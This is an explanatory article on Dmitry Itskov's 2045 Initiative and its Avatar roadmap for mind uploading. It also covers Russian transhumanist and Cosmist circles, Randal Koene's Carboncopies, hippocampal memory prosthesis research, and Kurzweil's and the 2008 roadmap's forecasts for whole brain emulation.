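# The 2045 Initiative, Whole Brain Emulation and Transhumanist Networks

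## What was the 2045 Initiative, and where did it stand among Russian transhumanists?

The 2045 Initiative is a Russian nonprofit organisation that the media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011. It aims to move a person's mind from the ageing body into an artificial one by 2045, and so extend life indefinitely. The idea belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The plan's most ambitious step relies on whole brain emulation, a line of research whose followers hope to measure a particular brain closely enough that a computer model could behave as that brain would. Itskov brought transhumanists and brain emulation researchers together at two Global Future 2045 (GF2045) congresses, in Moscow in February 2012 and in New York in June 2013.

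Itskov, a native of Bryansk, was about thirty when he started. He had made his fortune with New Media Stars, a web publishing company in Moscow. UPI called him a multimillionaire in June 2013, but the headline of a profile that spring, Rubleva (2013), in *I, Robot*, called him a billionaire. He told Rubleva that one day in 2005, sitting in his office, he realised that earning and spending money had begun to bore him and that he wanted a large social project. In Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045* he gave more personal reasons: the deaths of his grandparents, and the example of Stephen Hawking, who went on living and working in a body that could hardly move. He does not seem to have come out of the transhumanist scene. According to Singularity Weblog's *Dmitry Itskov*, an interview from March 2012, he did not at first know the concept of the singularity, the futurists'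 name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life.

The organisation was originally named Russia 2045 and called itself a "strategic social movement" in Russia. Abroad, it used the name "2045 Initiative". Its main scientific aim was to transfer personality to a "more advanced non-biological carrier" (Koene and Tuchina, 2013). That wording comes from *Второй международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*, a report on the New York congress for a Russian philosophy journal. Koene was the initiative's science director, so the account is a friendly one. According to the journal, the movement had more than 15,000 supporters in 2012 and more than 30,000 a year later, but there is no explanation of what made someone a supporter.

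Itskov always spoke of much more than medicine. *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*, Tuchina's (2012) report for the same journal, describes his closing speech in Moscow, in which he named three directions for human evolution up to the twenty-third century: technologies of immortality, the transfer of personality into a non-protein carrier, and expansion into space. Many speakers at the congress presented a remade human being as the answer to an ecological, economic or moral crisis of civilisation. About 1,500 people attended over three days, and the more than fifty speakers included neuroscientists, a cosmonaut, a yoga master and an archbishop.

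### The four Avatars

The core of the programme was the Avatar project, with four stages. The dates below are the ones usually given for the initiative's roadmap.

| Stage | Body | Where the mind runs | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | A humanlike robot, under remote control by thought | The user's brain, still in the user's body | 2015–2020 |
| Avatar B | A robot with a life-support system for a brain | The user's brain, after a transplant | 2020–2025 |
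| Avatar C | A robot with an artificial brain | A model of the user's brain | 2030–2035 |
| Avatar D | A body resembling a hologram | A computer | 2040–2045 |

Timur Shchukin, a psychologist who coordinated the movement, told the Moscow congress that Avatar A was the most fully worked-out part. He divided it into building the robot, building the interface that would read commands from the brain, and training the operator. Steering a whole humanlike body directly from neural signals is, as Shchukin said, far from trivial, and it would require new skills from the operator as well as better electronics.

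Avatar B rested on an argument from Alexander Kaplan, a Moscow State University physiologist who had founded Russia's first laboratory for brain–computer interfaces and belonged to the movement's initiating group. He argued that brain cells mostly die because the organs that supply them fail, and that a brain might last 200 or 300 years if the supply continued. Avatar B therefore required blood substitutes, an artificial circulation and a two-way link between the brain and its robot. *О новой стратегии развития человечества* (Koene and Tuchina, 2013), a second report on New York, lists a further requirement of Kaplan's scheme, a chemical and neural "emulation" of having a body, since the isolated brain would still need the signals that a body normally sends it. Kaplan thought that within five to ten years this work, together with advances in robotics, would open the way to a complete prosthetic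 body. His figure of 200 or 300 years was an extrapolation. Many neurons outlive other cells in a normal lifetime, but this is little evidence of how they would fare in a third century.

Avatar C differs fundamentally from the earlier stages of the plan because it no longer uses a living brain. Avatar D then gives a mind already running on a computer a different way to appear in the world.

Accounts of the timetable differ most over the last two stages. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) gave 2020, 2025 and 2035 for the first three. UPI gave the same dates for A and B but placed Avatar C between 2030 and 2045, and D by 2045. Danaylov (2012), in *2045*, reproduced the text of a video manifesto that put the first successful transfer of a personality in 2035 and hologram bodies between 2040 and 2050, alongside bodies made of tiny robots that can take any shape. Some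 of the disagreement may come from reporters counting different things, since a first successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a working service. The manifesto was also a loose document, which promised flying cars in test operation by 2020 and an Avatar "as popular as a car".

UPI's reporter went further and wrote that researchers had already devised Avatars A, B and C in parallel fields. The evidence was a chip that Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California had used in rats to replace the function of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. This was serious neural engineering, but the rest of the rat's brain still did everything else, and no one had transferred a whole mind.

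### What Avatar C asks for

Strictly speaking, whole brain emulation is a software model of one particular brain, built from detailed measurements, that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. People hope this method would achieve mind uploading, the popular name for moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Explaining the idea in Moscow, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a very detailed model of a specific human brain, running on a computer, would allow backup copies and a potentially endless existence. He thought this was a likelier way to reach extreme longevity in the long run than biological methods, which might only keep people alive until the digital method was ready.

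Only Avatar C requires developing whole brain emulation. Avatar A needs a good interface and Avatar B needs surgery and life support, and both could succeed completely without anyone knowing how to model a brain. Avatar D assumes that C has already succeeded. Progress with thought-controlled robots, or with keeping brains alive, is very little evidence about whether C is feasible. The roadmap is misleading in this respect because it presents the four stages as successive steps.

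David Dubrovsky, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, made the philosophical case for C. He relied on a principle he called the isofunctionalism of systems, which holds that things with different physical properties can carry out the same function, as an artificial tooth does when it replaces a natural one. Dubrovsky argued that such replacements have no limit in theory, so the information processes that make up a person's subjective experience could also run on a non-biological base. The analogy only partly supports his argument. We know what a tooth is for and can check whether the replacement does it, but it is disputed whether function is all there is to preserve in experience. Speakers at the initiative's own events raised this dispute. In New York, the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff objected that it would be a mistake to treat neurons as the basic level, and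 the physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain does a great deal of computing, mostly unconscious, but that consciousness is different in principle.

### ReBrain

The initiative also funded at least one Russian scientific project, ReBrain (or ReBrain.2045), which aimed to reverse-engineer the human brain. Witali Dunin-Barkowski, founder of the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics, led the project through an "internet laboratory" named after David Marr, a British pioneer of computational neuroscience. Koene and Tuchina state in both of their reports that Russia 2045 financed the work, but neither report gives the amount.

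Dunin-Barkowski presented a short timetable in Moscow. His group would spend 2013 analysing experimental data on how the brain works and 2014 identifying and describing the principles. He hoped to have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. By then, another group under Alexander Galushkin would have the hardware ready, and a full-scale working model would probably be assembled no later than 2021. Sixteen months later, in New York, he and his colleague Ksenia Solovyeva said they had formulated the main principles of information processing in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. They expected to have a basic set of data for a working prototype of an artificial human brain by 2016.

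This seems to conflict with the initiative's own manifesto of June 2012, which scheduled ReBrain for 2030 to 2035 and called it a "colossal project", by the end of which world science would come "very close" to understanding the principles of consciousness. The two timetables were made public within four months of each other but are more than a decade apart. Perhaps the manifesto meant a later, worldwide effort of the same name; otherwise, nobody had reconciled the two plans.

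The published work that followed was more modest. In January 2016, Solovyeva, Karandashev and colleagues (2016), with Dunin-Barkowski as the last author, described a new class of attractor networks in *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing*. Theorists often explain memory with attractor networks, in which the activity of model neurons settles into stable patterns. Such networks usually acquire their connections by learning, but in this new class the connections are inborn. Each model neuron carries molecular markers, and a measure of distance between markers determines which neurons connect. The team worked out when stable states exist and which kinds of model neuron can support them, and found that adding these networks to standard learning machines brought significant advantages. Dunin-Barkowski has since published a model of the cerebellum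 and reported that it can work without an external error signal reaching the cells of the inferior olive, the part of the brainstem that many theories treat as the cerebellum's source of correction.

Both papers are a familiar kind of theoretical neuroscience, and it is not clear that Itskov funded either of them. They are also far from an adequate scheme of the brain. More fundamentally, ReBrain's aim did not match what Avatar C required. The aim was to find general principles of how any cortex or cerebellum processes information, but an emulation needs the particular details of one person's brain, which even a perfect theory of the cerebellum would not supply.

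### Among the Russian immortalists

Russia had an organised transhumanist scene a decade before Itskov arrived. The Russian Transhumanist Movement traces its origin to Bessmertie.ru ("immortality"), a website that Dmitry Ryazanov set up in late 2000. The movement claims more than 5,000 members and campaigns for immortality and unlimited development for every person. Its projects cover cryonics, cyborgisation, digital immortality, head transplants and a systematic chart of human ageing, and nearly every part of the Avatar plan has a counterpart among them. Danila Medvedev, a futurist and one of the movement's founders, sits on its coordinating council. He has also chaired the board of KrioRus, a Moscow company that since 2006 has frozen the dead, or only their brains, in liquid nitrogen in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

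Cosmism is older than either. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's "common cause" was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived and settle them across the cosmos. The rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky built on his ideas, and Soviet intellectuals of the 1970s grouped these writers under one label, as The Conversation recounts. Fedorov still has active followers, who have a museum-library in Moscow headed by Anastasia Gacheva.

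The fullest study of these groups is *The Future of Immortality* (Bernstein, 2019), which draws on a year and a half of fieldwork among the transhumanists by Anya Bernstein, an anthropologist at Harvard. It covers cryonicists, researchers on ageing, neurotechnology enthusiasts and Cosmists. An earlier article, *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015), treats cryonics and the plans for robotic bodies and "consciousness transfer" as competing practices of immortality. Their supporters disagree partly about what a person is. People who freeze a whole body think that the body matters, or at least may turn out to matter. KrioRus's brain-only option is based on the assumption that personality lies in the long-term memories stored in the brain. The premise of Avatar C is that even the brain is dispensable once somebody has copied the right pattern. Bernstein traces the disputes to these different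 assumptions about what a human is, an idea that Russian thinkers have kept redefining since before the revolution.

The Fedorovians also disagree with everyone else about who gets to be saved. Bernstein told Kuchinov in *Anya Bernstein* that Gacheva's mother, the scholar Svetlana Semenova, refused a place at KrioRus because she did not want to come back with a handful of chosen ones. Semenova believed resurrection had to include everybody at the same time. The Fedorovians believe in apocatastasis, or universal salvation, and once spent a quarter of an hour teaching a group of transhumanists to pronounce the word. The group included Medvedev, whom Bernstein calls "an absolute atheist". Bernstein said the two camps argue and periodically denounce each other, but also depend on each other because they have nobody else to talk to.

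The conflict between the Russian Orthodox Church and the transhumanists is one of the main subjects of Bernstein's article, and cryonics shows why it arose. In Orthodox tradition, the soul leaves for good forty days after death, and storing a corpse for later revival goes against this belief. Cryonicists regard death as a gradual process that ends only when the body decomposes. Families who freeze only the brain can still bury the body, with the signs of the removal hidden, and KrioRus's clients have found that this prevents quarrels with relatives and priests.

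Itskov approached religion differently from other Russian transhumanists. Kuchinov, in the interview with Bernstein, called Itskov's outlook a New Age Buddhism. Bernstein herself said that eastern traditions had inspired him, which made him something of an exception in a field that mostly grew out of a modernised Christianity. He invited clergy to speak, and at the New York congress Christian, Hindu, Buddhist and Jewish representatives joined scientists at a round table. The Tibetan lama Phakyab Rinpoche compared the Avatar project there with yogic practices for transferring consciousness into another body. The lama thought the technology was possible and said that its worth would depend on the organisers' motives. Itskov had also discussed the project with the Dalai Lama, who reportedly gave his blessing. These contacts did not amount to a reconciliation with the Moscow Patriarchate.

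The initiative's strongest ties to its neighbours were personal. Shchukin, the movement's coordinator, worked with Itskov at the start. He and Pavel Luksha, of the Skolkovo management school in Moscow, are also founders of NeuroNet, a group that wants to link human brains directly into a collective consciousness. Bernstein does not count the two men as immortalists proper, since they are concerned with the survival of humanity as a whole, and transhumanists rejected the idea of merging minds. Kaplan and Dunin-Barkowski linked the initiative to academic neuroscience, and Dunin-Barkowski's link was also financial. The initiative had an institutional link through its events as well, since a centre for "megahistory" at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Oriental Studies co-organised the Moscow congress.

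The connection to the Russian Transhumanist Movement and KrioRus looks much weaker. The Initiative shared a city, an audience and a goal with both groups, but Tuchina names two organisers of the 2012 congress and neither group is one of them. There is also no sign that money passed between the Initiative and either group. The link to Fedorov is a similarity of ideas. Itskov's combination of immortality, moral renewal and space travel sounds very Cosmist, and a philosopher of spaceflight was in Moscow to discuss it. But Fedorov wanted to raise all the dead in their bodies, as a duty of children to their parents, whereas the Avatar project offered the living a replacement body.

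The Initiative's likeness to Cosmism may not even have helped it. The Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 that has received funds from the presidential administration, promotes Cosmism as a Russian national idea and opposes it to transhumanism, which its members regard as a Western project to free the individual from human nature. By that standard, a plan to put minds into machines would count as transhumanism, even with a Russian founder.

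### Officials, investors and the years since

The movement's manifesto called on Russia to lead the work, and Itskov had earlier worked on publicity campaigns for United Russia, the governing party, with the parliamentary deputy Konstantin Rykov. In Moscow the head of the space cluster at the Skolkovo Foundation, the government's flagship innovation centre, sent a warm video greeting. But when Rubleva asked about official backing in the spring of 2013, Itskov said he had spoken to some officials and that it had been "inconclusive". She judged that the danger to his project was indifference, whereas earlier Russian immortalists had faced repression. NeuroNet, by contrast, did obtain state funding, so the Russian state was willing to fund some speculative neurotechnology.

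Itskov also hoped for private money. In June 2012 he published an appeal to everyone on the *Forbes* list of billionaires. He received no public answer, though he said there was some interest in private. By the following spring his pitch had become commercial. *Fortune* reported the reasoning that entrepreneurs would not stay interested for ten or twenty years unless the project created business opportunities along the way, and UPI expected him to show investors a series of products in New York. This commercial approach also set him somewhat apart from other Russian transhumanists. Alexey Turchin, a prominent figure in the Russian movement, has often argued that nobody will achieve immortality as a commercial enterprise, and Bernstein found the libertarianism of American transhumanists unusual among Russian ones.

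At the end of the Moscow congress, Itskov announced that GF2045 would become a yearly event. It was held only once more, in New York, where a robot double of the Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro told the audience that it would speak without a human helper the next year. In 2016 Itskov appeared in a BBC *Horizon* documentary and repeated that his ultimate goal was to transfer a personality into a new artificial carrier. No later activity by the initiative is known.

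## How did Randal Koene and Carboncopies connect the initiative with emulation research?

Randal Koene, the initiative's science director, had been working towards brain emulation for almost two decades before he took the post. He came to computational neuroscience from physics and electrical engineering, and *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) dates his work on rebuilding the function of neural tissue to 1994. He also took over the Mind Uploading Research Group, an early circle of enthusiasts, from Joe Strout. In 2007 he attended a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford, which led to the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who builds machines for slicing and imaging brains, also attended. Koene, Hayworth and Sandberg all spoke at Itskov's New York congress in 2013.

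Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert then founded Carboncopies, a group that promotes "substrate-independent minds". Koene uses this term for minds whose processes could run on many kinds of hardware, including the brain. Carboncopies was mainly a coordinating body. Koene said its job was to look at the whole problem, find projects that might fit together and get the people behind them talking.

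Koene described this history at the Moscow congress on 17 February 2012, when he worked for Halcyon Molecular, a genome sequencing company. By April 2013, IEET's *Artificial General Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2013) listed him as science director of the 2045 Initiative, so he probably joined after the lecture. The post gave him influence over the programme of the New York congress. In *Global Future 2045*, his review of that congress, Koene explains that the initiative invited speakers from his network of advisers and contacts to cover each part of a roadmap to emulation.

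### The four requirements

The roadmap had four parts, which Koene (2012), in *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime 1*, had already set out in Moscow.

The first requirement is to choose a level of detail and test whether it is enough. Below that level, a model describes only inputs and outputs, not mechanisms, and Koene called whatever lies there a black box. A modeller could treat a whole person as a black box, training a program on video, audio and diaries until it imitates them, or could treat each brain region as one. Koene chose neurons, or parts of neurons, because neuroscientists know far more about how these pass signals than about the strategies the brain uses at higher levels. This choice is a hypothesis, and if a model built from neurons behaves wrongly, researchers may have to add something they left out, such as the glial cells that surround the neurons.

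The second requirement is to map the structure, the connections between neurons known as the connectome. The third is to measure function, or how each element in the map responds to its inputs. The fourth is a platform, the hardware and software that would run the finished model. Koene hoped for chips designed around the way neurons work, and gave IBM's SyNAPSE project as an example.

### Why a map is not enough

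Much of the second half of Koene's (2012) lecture, *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime 2*, is about two tempting shortcuts. One is to skip mapping the brain's connections and instead infer them by recording many neurons at once and seeing how the cells influence each other. But a brain shows only a little of what it can do in any one period. Koene said researchers might have to record from birth to capture every memory and every possible response.

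The other shortcut is to skip measuring function. Researchers would photograph each neuron in fine detail, use a library to look up how cells of that shape usually behave, and build an electrical model from the result. Koene objected that cells of the same shape may not all behave alike, and that the images contain errors. Neural networks cope well with random errors but badly with systematic or cumulative ones, such as those caused by a microscope that is out of focus in some areas or a knife that leaves the same flaw in slice after slice.

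Systematic errors in estimating a neuron's inputs matter more than random ones. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs, and the estimate of each is off by about 10% at random. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by only about 0.1%. But if the method makes every input look 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high, and the neuron passes the error on to the next cell.

In principle, researchers could correct such errors by adjusting the finished model until it behaved properly. Koene thought this hopeless for a system of 100 billion neurons, even with quantum computers. His solution was "system identification", an engineering method for working out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. The brain as a whole is too complicated for this, so researchers would divide it into subsystems small enough to describe separately, and fit a model to each. They would need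 measurements of each subsystem's inputs and outputs, which a map of the wiring does not provide.

The argument is persuasive about the risk, but less persuasive about how much structure alone can reveal. Koene himself mentioned a counterexample. In 2011 Briggman and colleagues recorded what cells in a retina responded to, then sliced and reconstructed the same tissue, and found they could predict the responses from the wiring. Koene replied that this works when you already know a lot about the system, as people do about the retina.

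Members of Koene's own network also disagreed about what an emulation requires. Hayworth's central thesis in New York was that the structural connections among our neurons encode our identity. He founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which wants hospitals to preserve the brains of dying patients for later scanning. But a preserved brain has no activity to record, so if Koene was right that an emulation needs functional measurements from the individual brain, scanning a preserved one might never be enough.

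### What the New York speakers had to show

Theodore Berger came closest to demonstrating system identification with his hippocampus chip, and he received a standing ovation. The hippocampus helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones, and signals within it pass from a field called CA3 to one called CA1. Berger's group recorded from both fields and fitted a model that predicts when CA1 cells fire from the firing of CA3 cells. For each CA1 cell, the model computes w = u + a + ε, where u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the cell's own previous spikes, and ε is noise. The cell fires when w reaches a threshold. A chip that runs the model can stimulate CA1 when the natural link fails.

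The group tested this in rats with a task that depends on short-term memory. The rat presses one of two levers, waits for up to 30 seconds while poking its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall, and then sees both levers. It gets water only if it presses the one it did not press before. USC Viterbi's *Thirty Seconds Or Less* describes a June 2011 experiment in which a drug blocked the memory of trained rats and the device restored it. A later review, *Memory Prosthesis*, puts their success rate at over 90% with the device and under 50% without it. Since there are only two levers, the rats without the device did no better than guessing.

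The pattern and timing of the stimulation mattered. Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, report that pulses delivered as trained rats pressed the first lever improved their later choices, but the same pulses three seconds later made no difference, and neither did scrambled patterns. The team then sent patterns from trained "donor" rats to five "recipients" that had never experienced the longer delays. The recipients did significantly better with the stimulation than without it, but worse than fully trained rats.

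Dambrot wrote that the recipient animal behaved as if it had formed the memory itself. This is a generous reading, because the recipient had just pressed the same lever as the donor. The pulses helped it remember something it had experienced 8 to 16 seconds earlier, but did not transfer an unfamiliar fact from the donor's brain.

Berger told the congress that his group was also testing the device in non-human primates and that human trials should begin within a few years, which they did. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports a test in which patients saw a simple image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out of four or five. Stimulation based on each patient's correct answers improved performance by 37% over baseline. The group followed this with *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*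 (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024). Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Neural Prosthetic Device Can Help Humans Restore Memory* (2024) reports that the largest changes were in people with impaired memory.

This work in rats is the best evidence for Koene's third requirement. He reasonably called it a proof of concept, since it shows that a model fitted to one small part of an individual brain can perform some useful function there. But each rat had only 32 electrodes, and the device bridged one connection inside the hippocampus. Berger joked that it would not bring back a schoolteacher's name that you had forgotten.

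For the second requirement, Hayworth presented a machine he had helped invent for mapping structure. A diamond knife cuts preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices, which the machine collects on a long plastic tape for an electron microscope to photograph. In the older method, researchers photograph the face of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and photograph again, which destroys each layer and does not suit large volumes. With the tape, they can return to any slice. Hayworth said that electron microscopes could already show every synapse, and that the open question was which molecular details at the synapses and in the cell nuclei must be preserved to keep memory and identity. That question falls under the first requirement, because scanning cannot establish what level of detail is enough.

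Ed Boyden of MIT, a pioneer of optogenetics, offered tools for the third requirement. Optogenetics makes selected neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on and off. This is useful for system identification because experimenters can choose the input instead of waiting for the brain to supply it. His group had also built three-dimensional probe arrays and robots that record from inside single cells in living brains. More than a thousand research groups were using its tools, presumably mostly for purposes other than uploading.

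Michel Maharbiz of Berkeley worked on how to record from many neurons over long periods. Implants break small blood vessels, may cause infection and gradually lose their signals. He proposed "neural dust", thousands of tiny sensors that would float free in the brain and draw power from ultrasound sent by a device under the skull. As Dambrot noted, this was only a theoretical proposal in 2013. Koene had outlined a similar idea in Moscow, with chips the size of a red blood cell powered by infrared light. He calculated that one small chip for every neuron would take up about a cubic centimetre in total. This answers the concern about space, but not the question of how to get billions of chips into position.

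Koene's review describes no talk devoted to the fourth requirement, the platform. Sandberg spoke about research ethics and argued that people who want a good future must also use good methods to reach it.

### Who paid for what

Itskov's money is easiest to trace in the New York congress, which cost $3 million, including payments to speakers, according to MIT Technology Review (2013). He had also commissioned a robotic copy of his head from the roboticist David Hanson as the event's high point. It arrived late, and Itskov kept it backstage, apparently because it was not realistic enough. Besides funding ReBrain, the initiative claimed to have hired 30 scientists, according to Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012), but it did not establish a comparable record of experiments.

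The work that impressed the audience in New York originated outside the initiative, and there is no sign that the initiative paid for the research that Berger, Hayworth, Boyden or Maharbiz presented. Berger said Itskov had begun courting him only a couple of months earlier, about two years after the rat experiment. Boyden and the Harvard geneticist George Church had recently been at the White House for the launch of a $100 million government programme of brain research. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who moved in the same circles, had observed in 2012 that the concrete science came from outside the project.

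Dillow and Krasnove (2013), in *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, pointed out that speaking at the congress did not imply a blanket endorsement, so the speakers should not be assumed to support the Avatar plan. Koene tended to blur the distinction between taking part and endorsing. He told Dambrot that emulation was now the target of leading neuroscientists around the world, including those at the congress, and cited a dinner beforehand at which researchers had recognised it as a valid goal. The guests at that dinner were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and Berger and Boyden had medical and scientific reasons for their work that did not depend on emulation.

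Church, who spoke at the congress, criticized the plan in the *New York Times*, saying it had "a lot of dots that aren't connected" and was "not a real road map". Martine Rothblatt, another speaker and the founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, defended it in the same article, saying it was no wilder than liver and kidney transplants had seemed in the early 1960s.

Rothblatt's comparison to organ transplants shows that medicine has made strange ideas routine, but it does not really answer Church, who was asking about the steps in between. Transplant surgeons had a working organ to move and could soon see whether it functioned in the patient. The comparison is therefore fair for Avatar B, the plan to keep a living brain in a robot, but poor for Avatar C, where someone would first have to build the replacement brain. Koene addressed some of these steps for Avatar C. His four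 requirements identified what researchers would have to learn, but not how to get from 32 electrodes to a whole brain.

### Carboncopies after the congresses

Koene's network continued after the congresses, and in January 2018 he, Hayworth and Berger spoke again at a Carboncopies workshop. Wiley (2018), in *Transcending Biology*, describes how Shawn Mikula had used a machine based on Hayworth's design to slice and image a whole mouse brain. Wiley, who sat on the Carboncopies board, concluded that emulation was practically certain to arrive, given enough interest, money and commitment.

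The group's view of the main obstacle has since changed. The Carboncopies Foundation's December newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes enormous progress in mapping brain structure, including complete connectomes of the fruit fly, while high-resolution recording from living brains remains difficult. The hardest task now is to turn the data into working models and test whether they are correct. According to the newsletter, nobody yet has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

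Some recent results suggest that brain structure reveals more about brain function than Koene's 2012 lecture implied. At a Carboncopies workshop in February 2025, Philip Shiu presented a model of the fruit fly brain that he and his colleagues had built from its connectome, using very simple model neurons. The model correctly predicted some neural activity and behaviour, including feeding responses. Carboncopies and Hayworth's foundation jointly offer $100,000 to the first team that can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Such an attempt would directly test Hayworth's thesis, although experts on a November 2025 panel still had questions about what "non-trivial" should mean.

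The largest Carboncopies project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, addresses the problem of checking whether a brain reconstruction is correct. If a team reconstructs a piece of real brain and the model behaves oddly, the mistake is hard to locate because nobody knows the correct reconstruction. The Challenge therefore uses artificial brains whose wiring and function the organisers know completely.

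First, a program called Netmorph, an extended version of one whose development Koene led in Amsterdam, grows realistic neurons with branching fibres and marks where they could form synapses. The BrainGenix software then selects and adjusts synapses and trains the circuit to perform a function. Next, it runs virtual experiments on the circuit to produce electron microscope images, electrical recordings and calcium images (which show activity through changes in fluorescence) like those a laboratory would get from real tissue, with adjustable noise and flaws. Competitors receive these data but aren't told the function, and have to build a working model. The main score depends on whether the model performs the hidden function, and further scores compare its activity and wiring with those of the original circuit.

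The idea goes back to the Moscow lecture, where Koene proposed using artificial networks of known structure and function to find out how much damage cumulative errors do. The organisers could now use the Challenge to measure that damage. For example, they could give competitors images with a consistent flaw and see at what point their models stop working. They could also withhold the electrical recordings and test how well teams do with structure alone.

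Carboncopies accepts that success on synthetic brains does not guarantee success on biological ones. An artificial brain contains only the mechanisms its designers thought to include, so a method could pass every test and still miss something that matters in living tissue. Koene and his colleagues presented the Challenge at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025 and were still preparing to launch it a month later.

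## Where did the date 2045 come from, and did emulation research support it?

The year in the initiative's name appears to come from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist who popularised 2045 as the date of the singularity. In March 2012 Ben Goertzel reported Kurzweil as saying that the name refers to this date. The concept was new to Itskov, so someone around him may have suggested the year. The year is unlikely to have come from neuroscience. The most detailed study of emulation at the time was Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), known as the 2008 roadmap. Its estimates of when computing power would be sufficient ranged from 2008 to 2201, depending on how much detail an emulation needs.

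### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil set out his reasoning in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, through several changes of technology, and he expected the growth to continue and speed up. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. An earlier version of this estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom list, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, giving 2 × 10¹⁶.

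Kurzweil calculated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would add 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so one year's machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought an expansion on this scale would transform human life. By the same reasoning, a year's new machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he considered that change too small to count, so the exact year depends on the ratio chosen as the threshold.

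The date also requires computing to improve very quickly. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing around 2020, which left 25 years for ten further tenfold increases, or one every two and a half years. The roadmap's supercomputer trend showed a tenfold increase every 3.7 years, and Kurzweil's own data from 1999 showed one every 6.7 years.

Uploading was a smaller part of the book. Kurzweil thought it would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, more than imitating the brain's general abilities would require, and called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for human-level AI. He now expected tiny robots to copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s.

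Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is about the total amount of machine intelligence, which could grow as he predicted without anyone emulating a brain. Itskov's date is a deadline for an engineering programme, and meeting it requires Avatar C, the robot with an artificial brain. The two claims were barely distinguished at the New York congress, where Kurzweil gave a talk titled "Immortality By 2045". According to Koene's review, he based his case on regular structures in the neocortex and the importance of pattern recognition in thought.

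Forecasts for AI have since moved towards Kurzweil's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large expert survey has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey. Prediction markets point to the 2030s. Kurzweil's date no longer looks extreme for AI, but these forecasts are very weak evidence about emulation.

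### The method in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom, who called the roadmap a first draft, divided the work into three capabilities. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image all of it. The second is interpretation, in which software aligns the images, traces every neuron, finds the synapses, identifies the cell types and estimates how each part behaves. The third is simulation, in which a computer runs the resulting model together with a simulated body and surroundings.

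Whole brain emulation doesn't require a theory of how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that a complete list of the brain's parts, with the rules for how each part affects its neighbours, would be enough to reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Itskov's ReBrain project took the opposite approach.

The hypothesis depends on scale separation, the roadmap's term for when small-scale events hardly affect larger scales except through a few summary quantities. A programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip, for example, because only the ones and zeros matter. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so predicting them requires simulating the small swirls as well. If the brain has scale separation at a suitable level, an emulation can leave out everything below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would otherwise be infeasible. They proposed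 testing this by modelling small pieces of brain at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the original tissue.

They distinguished eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. The dates below are their estimates of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second | Commodity computer trend | Supercomputer trend |
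|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level thought processes | Unknown | – | – |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | Unknown | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
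| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | – | – |

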